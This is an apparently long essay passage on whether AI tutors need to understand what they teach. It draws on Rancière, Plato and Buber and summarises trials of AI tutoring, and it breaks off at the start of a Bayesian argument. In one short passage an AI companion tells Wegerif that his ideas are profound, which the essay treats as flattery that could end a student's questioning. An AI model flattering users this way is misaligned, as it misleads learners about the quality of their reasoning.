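But Lilith can already explain, infer and handle new cases. If understanding a subject consists in doing these things, she understands climate change as well as her students do and just refuses to believe it. Malfatti requires a teacher like Lilith to understand the theory properly. The example therefore suggests that a tutor could teach physics without believing any of it, which matters if language models have no beliefs. It doesn't support the idea that a tutor could teach a subject while understanding it only as well as Ian understands routers.

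### Why understanding is harder to pass on than knowledge

If a history teacher knows that Columbus reached America in 1492 and tells a student who has good reason to trust her, the student normally comes to know it too. Understanding is harder to pass on this way. A physicist can explain clearly and correctly why two balls fall at the same rate, and a student can believe every sentence and still be unable to apply the explanation to another case. Many philosophers, Hills among them, explain this difference by saying that understanding involves abilities, as Malfatti notes. A student may need to practice using an explanation, just as a player who has been told how to take a penalty still needs to practice kicking the ball.

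Many teachers hold a similar view of learning. *A Cybernetic Perspective on Generative AI in Education* (Griffiths, Frías-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two models that coexist in schools. In the transmission model, a teacher delivers knowledge to a student, and curricula and lesson plans usually assume that this is possible. In the constructivist model, which goes back to the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky, students build their understanding from what they already know and do. Griffiths and colleagues add that students also make sense of lectures and even television programmes, so they can build their own understanding without a conversation.

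A teacher must understand the subject if understanding has to pass from teacher to student, but not if the student builds it herself from what the teacher supplies. In that case, the teacher's understanding is only one of the things that might help. Malfatti mentions a simple case in a note, where someone who already partly understands a subject uses a piece of information to understand it better, even though the speaker has no idea what it means. The student with the tied balls was in that position, since she could find the contradiction in her assumptions whether or not the tutor saw it.

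The teacher's understanding is still useful in the constructivist model, because the student needs material that suits what she already thinks, and someone has to select it.

### Jacotot's students and the textbook

*The Ignorant Schoolmaster* (1987), by the French philosopher Jacques Rancière, retells the story of Joseph Jacotot, a French teacher in exile who began lecturing at Louvain in 1818. Many of his students knew no French, and he knew no Flemish. He had them buy a bilingual edition of Fénelon's novel *Télémaque* and told them, through an interpreter, to learn the French text with the help of the translation and to repeat what they had learned until they could recite it. When he later asked them to write in French about what they had read, he expected terrible mistakes, but their work was so good that he began to doubt whether students needed explanations.

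Jacotot's students learned to read and write French. They got the meanings from a translation of Fénelon's text and worked out how the language fitted together by comparing the two. Jacotot set the task and insisted that they carry it out. He could not explain French to them, but he knew it perfectly well and could tell good French from bad when he read their essays.

He then taught painting and the piano, in which he had no competence. Rancière argues that an ignorant master can still make a student pay attention by asking what she sees, what she thinks about it and where in the book she found it. The master can check whether she has really looked, even if he can't check whether her answer is right. On this account, the student uses her own intelligence to work on the book, and the master's will keeps her at it. An illiterate parent could help a child learn to read in the same way, starting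 from a prayer the child knows by heart.

The story comes largely from Jacotot and his followers, and Rancière tells it to support the principle that everyone should treat all intelligences as equal. There was no comparison group, and any students who failed to learn the piano from a teacher who couldn't play it are unlikely to have left accounts. The story makes only a more limited claim plausible, that someone who insists on careful reading may be enough if a good book contains the subject and the student is willing to work. A program can easily ask "Where in the text did you find that?", as ELIZA could have in 1966. It is less clear whether a program can insist on anything, or whether a student would feel that it had.

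Textbooks are a familiar counterexample to the claim that a teacher must understand what is taught. A student can learn from a chapter on mechanics why a heavier cart accelerates more slowly under the same force, although the book understands nothing. The author understood the subject, chose the order of the chapters and guessed which mistakes readers would make, and the student learned by working through the text and exercises. Someone could reply that the author is the teacher and the book only her means of teaching, in which case the teacher does understand the subject.

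That reply is fair, but if we accept it, we can no longer infer from a successful lesson that an AI tutor understands what it teaches. If the understanding behind a book can be entirely its author's, the understanding behind a tutor's lesson could belong to Galileo, the textbook writers and the teachers whose words were used to train it. We would have to find out how much the program added. A book adds nothing once it is printed. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that if you question written words, you get the same answer every time, so a reader's misunderstanding can go uncorrected for years.

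### Plato's questioner

Plato's *Meno* contains a famous illustration of the opposite view, that a teacher has to understand what is taught. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long, and so an area of four square feet, and asks an uneducated slave boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy answers four feet, and Socrates gets him to see that this would give an area of sixteen. The boy then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates draws four of the original squares together and cuts each in half with a diagonal. Each half has an area of two square feet, and the four halves around the centre form a tilted square with an area of eight. The boy sees that the sides of this new square are the diagonals of the original ones.

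Socrates claims that he taught the boy nothing and only asked questions. But Socrates drew the diagonal, and he could hardly have chosen that line without knowing that it would solve the problem. His questions also depended on understanding why the boy had doubled the side. Socrates says that the boy has only true opinions so far, and would need to be asked about the same things many times and in different ways before he knew them.

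According to the University of Adelaide's *AI and Plato clash*, Steven Stolz, Ali Lucas Winterburn and Edward Palmer argued in 2024 that language models are unsuited to the role of Socratic teacher. Plato held that real knowledge comes from the mind's insight into unchanging, perfect "forms" beyond the physical world, and the three say language models do not meet this standard. They add that a Socratic teacher needs a strong foundation of knowledge and must anticipate how the student will reason, which Stolz says is difficult for current models.

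The argument about the forms will not persuade anyone who doesn't already believe in them. The claim about anticipating a student's reasoning is much more useful because researchers can test it. Stolz and his co-authors did not test it, but compared Plato's philosophy with the literature on AI. The models in MathTutorBench often missed a student's first mistake, which supports Stolz's claim for models of that period but not the stronger claim that a language model *could not* play Socrates.

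Plato also describes a questioner who knows less. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates compares himself to a midwife who is past having children, saying that he has no wisdom of his own to offer but can test whether other people's ideas are sound. A teacher like this doesn't need to know the answer, but he has to follow the student's argument well enough to notice when two of her statements conflict. That takes some understanding, and more than the substitute teacher needed to read a question from his card.

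Rancière thinks instead that Socrates knows too much. By leading the boy to an answer Socrates already has, he also teaches the boy that he needs a Socrates to find it. Rancière has a point, because the boy would probably not have thought of the diagonal himself and might be just as lost with the next problem. But if Socrates had not shown him the diagonal, he might have tried one length after another until he gave up. Whether a student is helped more by questions from someone who knows the answer or by being repeatedly told to keep looking depends on the student and the problem.

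### Which parts of teaching need a grasp of the subject

The physics lesson involves several kinds of teaching, and they demand very different things of the tutor:

| What the tutor does | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| States a fact | "Without air, all bodies fall at the same rate" | A correct source |
| Asks a prepared question | The tied balls | A card and a sign of when to use it |
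| Checks that the student is working | "Which line in the book makes you think so?" | Persistence |
| Marks an expected answer | "Faster" or "slower" | An answer key |
| Judges an unexpected answer | "They come out even because of the air" | Seeing what else follows from it |
| Makes up a new case | Dropping the balls on the Moon | Knowing which condition to change |

Suppose the student finds the contradiction and then writes: "I get it now. The heavy ball does fall faster, but it also hits the air harder, so they come out even." Her conclusion is close to what she would see if she dropped two such balls in a classroom, so a tutor that compared her message with the right answer might congratulate her. But her explanation implies that the heavy ball would land first if there were no air, which is the mistake she started with. A tutor that recognized this could ask what would happen on the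 Moon, then tell her that astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather there in 1971 and they landed together.

A careful author could add this mistake to a script, as AutoTutor's experts did with common misconceptions, but students also make many mistakes that no author has anticipated. A tutor that regularly finds the source of such mistakes and invents cases that expose them must keep track of how weight, air and motion depend on one another. It is hard to see how it could do this without some understanding of the content.

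Human tutors do not set a very high standard for understanding students. A 2004 study by Michelene Chi, Stephanie Siler and Heisawn Jeong examined whether tutors could tell what students understood about the human circulatory system. The tutors could judge roughly how much of the correct account a student had learned, but they were very poor at working out what the student believed instead. For example, a student may think that blood flows from the heart around the body and back in a single loop, with no separate trip to the lungs. Her tutor may notice that she hasn't mentioned the lungs but not realise that she has a complete, wrong picture of how blood flows.

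Students still learn from tutors like these, so tutoring can sometimes succeed without accurate diagnosis. If misjudging students disqualifies an AI tutor as a real teacher, it also disqualifies many people. But the tutors did understand the circulatory system. The study is evidence that understanding a subject doesn't show a person how someone else misunderstands it. It doesn't show that tutors who knew nothing about blood would have done as well, or how much more the students might have learned from tutors who saw their mistakes clearly.

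Knowing a subject very well can even get in the way of teaching it. In a 2003 study by Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino of 48 people training to teach in secondary schools, those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve problems told as stories. Beginners often find the stories easier, and Nathan and Petrosino call the teachers' mistake an "expert blind spot". For example, a waiter works for six hours, gets 30 dollars in tips and goes home with 90. A student who has never seen algebra can subtract the tips and divide the remaining 60 dollars by six to find that he earns 10 dollars an hour, but may be unable to solve 6*x* + 30 = 90. The study measured what future teachers believed about difficulty, not how much their pupils learned, but a teacher who puts equations first because of that belief may lose students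 who could have solved the story.

The physicist who lectures for twenty minutes on air resistance has the same problem. A language model could have it too, because being able to solve hard problems does not mean knowing which easy ones a twelve-year-old finds hard. Good answers on a physics exam are therefore weak evidence that a tutor will teach physics well.

The premise that teaching requires understanding is therefore too strong. A more limited claim still holds, that a teacher who can handle nearly anything students raise, lesson after lesson, must understand the subject. One good lesson does not show that the tutor is such a teacher, because the student may not have raised anything unexpected.

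### Whether learning from a machine can be dialogue

Some critics would accept that an AI tutor can teach, and even that it understands physics, but still deny that a student has a dialogue with it. They often draw on the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber's *I and Thou* (1923), which distinguishes two ways of relating to the world. In the *I-It* mode, a person treats something as an object to use or describe. In the *I-Thou* mode, she meets another as a whole and is fully present to it, and what matters happens between them. These critics hold that a student typing to an AI tutor is in the *I-It* mode, however friendly the replies.

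The Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin held that a dialogue can never have a last word, because any reply can lead to another and give a new meaning to what came before. He also thought that every speaker has in mind both the person addressed and a "super-addressee", an imagined listener who would understand perfectly. Depending on the time and place, this might be God, the court of history or science. When the student writes that it can't be both, she is addressing the tutor, but her super-addressee is physics, or at least logic. Bakhtin developed his ideas by studying the voices in Dostoevsky's novels, so he didn't think that dialogue needs two living people in a room.

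Wegerif and Major (2018), in *Buber, educational technology, and the expansion of dialogic space*, draw on Buber to argue that a person can learn through dialogue with a machine. Buber had described dialogue with a tree or a cat. They conclude that dialogue depends on a person's attitude towards the other, and that the other need not be conscious. If the student takes the right attitude, a "dialogic space" can open in which different views meet and she can change her mind. As evidence they cite ELIZA, a program that people talked to for hours and that, according to the paper, helped them with their problems. They don't claim that the computer understands. They regard it as an It that can only simulate a Thou, and they think this has advantages because it is patient and does not judge.

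Their classroom example is more convincing than ELIZA. Teachers often ask a question such as "What is the capital of France?", hear a short answer and say whether it is right. This leaves little room for thought when the teacher is human. When a computer asks the question, a group of children can discuss it for as long as they like before answering, because it isn't rude to keep a machine waiting. This is a good reason to think a simple program can lead to dialogue, but the dialogue is among the children. The program gives them something to talk about, as a puzzle on paper might.

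Wegerif and Major also mention AVATAR therapy, in which people who hear distressing voices talk to a digital face that represents the voice. A clinical trial found large benefits. But a human therapist speaks through the face, so the therapy's success is weak evidence about conversation with a machine.

Wegerif and Major make a reasonable case that a *student* can be in dialogue when her partner is a program. She can take its question seriously, compare it with what she believes and give up a claim. It doesn't follow that the program is in dialogue with her. Buber thought a relation was mutual, and a program can't even look back at her, as a cat can. Someone who holds that real dialogue requires both sides to be open to each other will say that Wegerif and Major have described only the student's side.

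In *Dialogic Intelligence*, Wegerif answers the objection that AI cannot take part in dialogue because it lacks empathy. He writes that dialogue is more about being challenged, and that a challenge can lead to a new idea. When he tells his own AI companion an idea, it usually replies that the idea is profound, so he asks it to imagine someone who disagrees and list that person's criticisms. This seems to work well for Wegerif, a professor who suspects flattery. But a student who is pleased to hear that her idea about air resistance is insightful might stop there, without having been challenged.

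A related worry is that a fluent tutor ends the discussion too soon. Huxley (2026), in *What Is the Role of AI Tutors in Dialogic Education?*, calls this "early closure", where the model settles on one plausible answer before the child has had time to understand the question. Huxley's slides set out a plan for doctoral research and report no results. The worry is about learning, and it would apply equally to an impatient human tutor who understood everything. Beale's instruction to withhold the answer at first would partly address it.

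Buber's objection is about the relationship, so even if a student learned more physics from the program than from any teacher, Buber could still say she had not met anyone. *A dialogic theoretical foundation for integrating generative AI into pedagogical design*, a DEFI paper by Imogen Casebourne and Wegerif, suggests another way to think about whom she has met. They want education to bring students into the long-running dialogues of a culture, with AI as a partner that widens the discussion. By this standard, the student who works through the problem of the tied balls has joined an argument with Galileo and Aristotle, and the program may have brought her into it without being one of the people she argued with.

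### Recognition and accountability

Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* argues that education is a social relationship in which teachers and students hold themselves accountable to each other. A teacher shows her class how to build an argument and what it is like to care whether the argument is any good. She can trust a student to try something difficult and be disappointed if he doesn't make an honest effort. According to the post, an AI tutor can demonstrate the skill but lacks the mental states needed to make a commitment or to respect anyone. Students know this, so its praise doesn't move them as a teacher's would.

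The part about mental states is harder to establish than the post suggests, because whether a language model has beliefs or experiences is disputed. The post mostly assumes that it has neither. Accountability is a better basis for the objection, because a student can hold a teacher, but not a program, responsible for misleading her.

According to some philosophers, a person who tells you something gives you her word that it is true, and her assurance is part of what justifies you in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out this position, called the assurance view. If a program can't give its word, a student who believes it lacks that part of the justification. Lackey objects to the view with an example about an eavesdropper. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who is just as good a judge of the friend's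 reliability, overhears. The friend has assured only you, but Evelyn seems to have just as good a reason to believe that the shop is open.

A student with an AI tutor may be in Evelyn's position. If the tutor is reliable and she has good reason to think so, she can learn from it that bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum. If the statement is false, though, she can't complain that the tutor broke its word. On this comparison, she lacks part of a relationship, but that doesn't make her knowledge of physics any worse.

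The Western University post also says that expectations, trust and the prospect of disappointing someone motivate students, and gives the example of people who sign up for an online programming course and don't stick with it. If that is right, a tutor that doesn't provide this motivation may teach less in practice, even if each of its explanations is as good as a teacher's. The post supports the claim with research on chatbot companions, which it says mostly make users with a mental illness lonelier and more anxious. Using a chatbot companion is quite different from taking a physics lesson, so the effect on students needs separate measurement.

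The relationship can also hold a student back. The post concedes that a student may be too embarrassed to raise an idea with a teacher who might judge her for it, and may then be better off asking an AI tutor. A student who still thinks, after a term of mechanics, that heavy things fall faster could easily be in that position.

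## What trials of AI tutors measured

Researchers can measure how much students learn from an AI tutor only by comparing them with students who did something else, such as reading a textbook, going to a class, chatting with a human tutor or practising on the same website with the tutor switched off. The same AI tutor can look excellent compared with one of these alternatives and no better than another.

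Because trials use different tests, researchers usually report an *effect size*. This expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores usually spread within a group:

effect size = (average of the tutored group − average of the comparison group) / SD

If the tutored students average 74, the others average 70 and the standard deviation (SD) is 10, the effect size is 0.4. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.8 SD moves a student from the middle of the comparison group to above about 79 per cent of it, and an effect of 0.08 SD moves her above about 53 per cent.

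### Tutors compared with texts

Students who used AutoTutor, the program that compares typed answers with an expert's list of points, gained on average about 0.8 SD more than students who spent the same time reading a textbook or similar material. But the difference could come from the conversation or from what the program and the textbook covered. A textbook chapter may leave out a point that AutoTutor's script includes, or bury it in material that isn't on the test.

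*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven experiments that compared tutoring with reading while keeping the content the same. Students learned to explain physical events in words. Some talked or typed with a human tutor, some used one of two computer tutors (a version of AutoTutor and a program called Why2-Atlas), and others studied texts.

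Dialogue beat the texts clearly and by a large margin when students who had never taken college physics studied material written for students who had. It did not reliably do better when the material suited the students' level, though the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

The pattern probably arises because a text written for more advanced students leaves out things a beginner needs. VanLehn and colleagues give the example of a tutor who asks how many chambers the heart has. The student asks what a chamber is, and the tutor explains. A text written for students who already knew the word would not have explained it.

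The results of earlier studies that VanLehn and colleagues reviewed depended largely on what the comparison group did. Students with interactive tutoring usually learned more than students who only read or listened, but usually not more than students who also answered questions or solved problems. Martha Evens and Joel Michael found both results in one subject, how medical events affect the heart and circulation. Students with expert human tutors did better than students who read a textbook that the tutors had written to cover the same content. In another experiment, all the students used a computer tutor that asked for predictions and marked them. Those who then discussed their mistakes with the program gained no more than those who got a printed explanation. Some of the benefit of tutoring may therefore come from making students work on problems, which doesn't require a conversation.

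A 2001 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues looked at how much a tutor needs to explain. College students studied a text about the heart with a tutor. The tutors first taught in their own way and did most of the talking. Chi's team then trained the same tutors to explain less and to use content-free prompts as much as possible. These are prompts that would fit a lesson on any subject, such as "Could you say more about that?" Students taught this way did most of the talking and learned about as much as the earlier students had.

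Students in both groups had the text explaining the heart in front of them. The tutors also knew the subject from earlier sessions and could use that knowledge to decide when to prompt. Students who participated more in the dialogue scored higher on the final test, but that may be because more motivated students both talked more and learned more.

### When the tutor is part of the lesson

In autumn 2023, physics lecturers at Harvard compared a tutor built on GPT-4 with their own active-learning classes, in which students work on problems together instead of listening to a lecture. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) reports on 194 students in a physics course for life-science majors. Each student took two lessons, a week apart, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. Half did the first lesson at home with the tutor while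 the rest attended a class, and the next week they swapped.

The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class. The gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain in class (1.75 points compared with 0.75). Students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor and about an hour in class. After adjusting for earlier physics results and other differences, Kestin and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.63 standard deviations. They consider this an underestimate because some students got the highest possible score. A method that avoids this problem gave an estimate of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations.

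GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes, so Kestin and colleagues put complete step-by-step answers to the physics problems into the tutor's prompt, the instructions and material that the model receives along with the student's messages. The tutor therefore did not have to solve the problems itself. The prompt also included instructions to keep students active, avoid overloading them and encourage them to persist. Instructions alone could not reliably keep the model on track through problems with several parts, so the researchers built a platform that took students through the parts in order. The lessons also included videos.

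The trial compared whole lessons, which differed in more than who was teaching. Students with the tutor worked at home at their own pace. Kestin and colleagues think the pace and the personal feedback explain most of the advantage, but no group worked through the same problems at home with the written answers and no chat. Students took the test right after the lesson, so the trial did not measure how much they remembered a month later. The results include 142 test scores from the AI lessons but 174 from the classes. If the students missing from the AI side were less keen, the tutor would look better than it was, and adjusting for students' earlier marks would only partly correct this.

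*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial that compared AI tutoring with human tutoring. The trial followed 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools for seven weeks as they practised maths on Eedi, an online platform with multiple-choice questions. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, the 91 in one group received a hint that Eedi had written in advance for that mistake, and the 74 in the other chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform decided at random whether a human tutor would write the messages or LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, would draft them. A qualified teacher read every draft and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

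LearnLM had a good deal of help from its prompt, which contained the question, the pupil's wrong answer and explanations of the misconception that Eedi's platform had identified behind that answer. Its instructions were to guide the pupil with short questions without revealing the answer. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, said the model also had detailed information about the topics pupils had covered over the previous 20 weeks, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026).

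| What the pupil did next | After a written hint | After a human tutor | After LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one later attempt in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because pupils answered a question on a new topic before receiving any help with it. LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 percentage points. On the researchers' assumptions, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true difference lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the credible interval), so the human tutors may have had a slight advantage. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM did better at 93.6 per cent. This is encouraging but not conclusive, and the LearnLM Team calls the trial exploratory.

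The same pupils had both kinds of session, so what they learned in one session could have helped them after a later one. The tutors also worked in both kinds, and some said they had picked up new ways of questioning pupils from LearnLM. If they used these in their own chats, the trial may have understated the model's advantage.

The supervisors sent 74.4 per cent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. When they stepped in, they most often changed the pace. One tutor said LearnLM would ask a pupil to dig deeper into an answer she had already got right, when she just wanted to go. The team found only five factual errors, but it checked only the drafts that supervisors had changed, so it would not have counted any error that a supervisor overlooked. The trial also had no group that used LearnLM unsupervised, so its results are for a model and a teacher working together.

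In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues compared an unsupervised AI tutor with the same practice software without AI, which neither of the other two trials did. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, practised maths on a platform called NUMI. The researchers randomly chose which students got AI help as well as the platform's ordinary support, and which had to master each exercise before moving on.

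Students with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they got more of the questions they reached right. The accuracy comparison is uncertain because the students who reached a given question with AI help may have differed from those who reached it without. On a test a week later, the most promising gains were among students who had AI help and also had to master each exercise. These gains were mostly on the first exercise they had practised and were only marginally significant, so they could fairly easily have been due to chance.

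### When students choose whether to ask

Many AI tutors appear alongside a student's work and respond only when the student asks a question. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of one such tutor, Khanmigo, which comes with the practice website Khan Academy. The trial took place in 18 middle schools, also in Hamilton County. The students were behind in maths and already had short daily sessions to help them catch up. In each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued as usual, with teacher-led practice, other maths software without a conversational AI, or both.

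Khanmigo's developers had set it up to withhold answers and respond with hints and questions about the problem on the screen. Khan Academy itself chose exercises to match each student's latest test scores.

Students in the Khanmigo grades scored about 0.06 SD higher per school year on the district's maths test, and about 0.08 SD higher in the second year. These averages include students who had caught up and left the sessions. For a student who took part throughout the second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate an effect of 0.14 SD. The program cost about $15 per student per year. Good one-to-one human tutoring produces around 0.3 SD but can cost several thousand dollars per student per year.

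The gains were close to what Oreopoulos and Low would have expected from the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI. That expectation comes from another study, which did not assign students at random, so it is weaker evidence than the trial. The trial cannot separate Khanmigo's effect from the website's because the students received both. Khanmigo may still have helped the students who did talk to it.

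Most students wrote to Khanmigo very little. Records from the second year show that nearly all of them (96 per cent) tried it, but the typical (median) student wrote to it on about one practice day in three, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were answers of a word or two, or clicks on a suggested question. Only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reports that many students wrote about something else or tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answers. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often students wrote.

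The Harvard effect was roughly ten times as large, but the Harvard students took a test on the lesson they had just finished, while the Tennessee students took a general maths test at the end of a term. An hour's teaching can have a large effect on a test about that hour and hardly any on a test of everything a student knows about maths, so the difference doesn't show that Harvard's tutor was ten times as good.

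A trial at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 had a worse result. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in many subjects. The researchers randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add an AI assistant to their classes (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and used course materials that the instructors selected.

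Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower in sections where students had access to the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report on the paper, gives the difference as 4.12 points out of 100, based on 1,353 students. For all 2,379 students, the estimated drop was 2.88 points, which was not statistically significant. Activity on the course website fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated drop in grades was larger for students who were the first in their families to go to university.

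But only 14.63 per cent of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40 per cent of those had a single session. Nearly three-quarters of their requests were for answers, explanations or solutions, and 0.7 per cent were for feedback on their own work. If the 4.12-point loss came only from harm to students who opened the assistant, and a similar share opened it in these courses, each of them would have lost about 28 points on average (4.12 ÷ 0.1463 ≈ 28), which is hard to believe.

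Access to the assistant may have lowered grades even among students who never opened it. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's own account, suggests that students may have gone to office hours less and spent less time with instructors and classmates. Students in both groups could also use ChatGPT or similar services, and those in the AI group may have felt freer to do so. The lower grades could also be due to chance, because with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers in the AI group could noticeably lower its average. The trial is a good reason not to assume that access to an AI tutor helps, but it shows little about what happens when a student works with one.

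Barshay also describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona could use in 2025–26. Students who solved more than 50 problems with it over the year scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test in the style of a state-wide exam than similar students who used it less or not at all. The study did not assign students at random, so those who solved more problems may have been keener on maths to begin with.

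### Effort, stress and simulated students

Some studies measure how tutoring feels to students. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) describes an experiment by Megan Ennion and colleagues at the University of Cambridge. They gave 149 students aged 16 to 18 maths problems above A-level standard, which nobody had taught them to solve. The students had help from a human tutor, a version of Khanmigo or a search engine without AI features.

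By the end, the AI group reported trying harder than the group with human tutors. On a five-point scale, students' ratings of how difficult the problems were fell by 0.39 points with a human tutor, 0.16 with the AI and 0.15 with the search engine. Afterwards, 5.8 per cent of the human-tutored students felt stressed, compared with 19.2 per cent of the AI group and 32 per cent of the search-engine group. The experiment was a single session at one college, and these ratings do not show which group learned most. Trying harder could mean that the AI group was learning more, or that the help it got was less useful.

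The AI tutor at Harvard did better on this kind of measure. Students rated their engagement at 4.1 out of 5 with the tutor and 3.6 in class. Kestin told the Harvard Gazette (2024), in *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, that he had not expected this. But his students compared the tutor with a large class, while Ennion's comparison group had a person's full attention.

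*Geist in the Machine* (Magee, 2026) tested AI tutors without human students. Language models played both the tutors and the learners, and another language model rated the tutors. Magee instructed the tutors to treat the learner as an independent person, an idea he took from Hegel's account of how people recognise one another. The instructions raised the tutors' ratings by 1.34 to 1.92 SD, a very large effect. Magee acknowledges that the instructions may only have made the tutors write the sort of thing that a language model associates with learning.

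Tests with simulated learners can easily go wrong. In an early version of Magee's experiment, a software bug meant that the learners saw only their own side of the conversation, so they could not learn anything from the tutor. Magee discovered this only after the results had prompted a theory about why some of the learners did badly. Ratings from such tests may help a developer choose between two sets of instructions, but they are not evidence that a person would learn more.

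### The Stanford review and other summaries

In November 2026, researchers at Stanford University's AI Hub for Education published a review of 52 studies of AI in education. All were randomised trials or *quasi-experiments*, which compare similar groups without assigning people at random. The previous edition, in March, covered 20. The new studies came out between October 2025 and June 2026, before the Khanmigo and Maryland papers.

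Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that students generally learned more when they used AI for explanations or practice than when they used it to complete their work, but neither use had consistently good results. EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* reports that some studies of explanation, practice and feedback found gains, while others found no significant advantage over ordinary teaching and practice. Interactive formats and adaptive practice questions may improve learning more than static digital textbooks, according to Meltzer's *AI tools might help teachers. Students?* Trials of AutoTutor had suggested the same twenty years earlier.

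Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. In maths practice, students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than students with only a textbook, and students with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers scored 127 per cent higher. Neither gain carried over to a later exam taken without AI, in which the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group and the AI tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group.

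The Stanford researchers warn against generalising from their review to American schools, because only 10 of the 52 studies involved school students or teachers in the United States. Trials also take so long that their results tend to be about models developers have since replaced. The Harvard tutor ran on GPT-4, LearnLM was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Maryland's assistant used GPT-4o.

A separate Stanford brief covers tutoring. Langreo's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (2026) reports that the strongest results so far come from AI tools that assist human tutors. In one trial that Oreopoulos and Low cite, tutors received suggestions from a language model as they taught, and their students' mastery of topics rose by four percentage points. Students of the least experienced tutors benefited most. Students used an AI tutor more when a person oversaw them, but the oversight did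 not raise their achievement.

Many published summaries are much more positive than Stanford's. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, describes an audit by Patrick O'Neill of Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana. O'Neill examined 14 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into an average effect. All 14 had concluded that AI improves learning, but he found that every one failed basic standards for such work. They mixed different kinds of AI, groups of students and measures of success, and many of the measures had nothing to do with academic achievement. One combined a study of AI in primary-school PE lessons with a study of simulations for medical students, and a few included studies that did not use AI.

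## What a learning gain shows about the tutor

A successful trial makes it tempting to reason like this:

1. Students learned a lot from the tutor.
2. They could not have learned so much unless the tutor understood the subject.
3. So the tutor understands the subject.

A well-run trial can establish the first premise. The second is questionable because other things in a tutoring session also help students learn. One is the students' own effort to explain. In Michelene Chi's 2001 study, students learned about as much when tutors gave content-free prompts as when they gave explanations. Students also get practice, and Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains from Khanmigo resembled those from practising on the same website without AI. People sometimes supply the answers, as the Harvard lecturers did by putting worked solutions into their tutor's prompt. People may also check what the tutor writes.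 In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, expert tutors could revise every message before a pupil saw it.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) compared explanation with guided practice. The researchers recruited 400 adults who could not yet write an equation for a simple fencing problem, and gave them three more. In one of these, a rectangular yard uses 500 feet of fencing and has a 10-foot gate in a side of length *x*, so the equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also read a general explanation, and a third read both that and an explanation of their own mistake, which Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote on the spot. The fourth group chatted with the same model, which was instructed to guide them to the answer with questions.

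People who chatted corrected 64 per cent of their mistakes during the chat. They later scored 0.24 SD higher on harder versions of the same problems than people who read explanations, a difference only just statistically significant. They did no better on the other test problems. Adding explanations of people's own mistakes to the general explanation had no detectable benefit.

The trial detected no added benefit from explaining a person's particular mistake, though doing so seems to take more understanding than repeating a general explanation. The chats did help, but the tutor's prompt contained the correct equation and a ready-made explanation. The chats also nearly doubled the length of the session, from about seven minutes to 13, and gave people several more attempts at each problem. No group spent the extra time on more problems, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the tutor's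 questions rather than from practice.

The transcripts reveal more about the tutor than the scores do. One participant left out a whole side of the yard because of the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant then wrote the correct equation. "Check your equation" might have led to the same correction, but it would not have shown that the tutor had noticed what was wrong.

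### How much a gain should change our minds

If a tutor that understood nothing could also have produced the gain, the gain is weak evidence of understanding. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes probabilities, lets us work out how weak. Let U be the claim that the tutor understands the subject, and G the finding that students gained. P(U) is the probability of U before the trial, and P(U | G) is its probability once we know about the gain:

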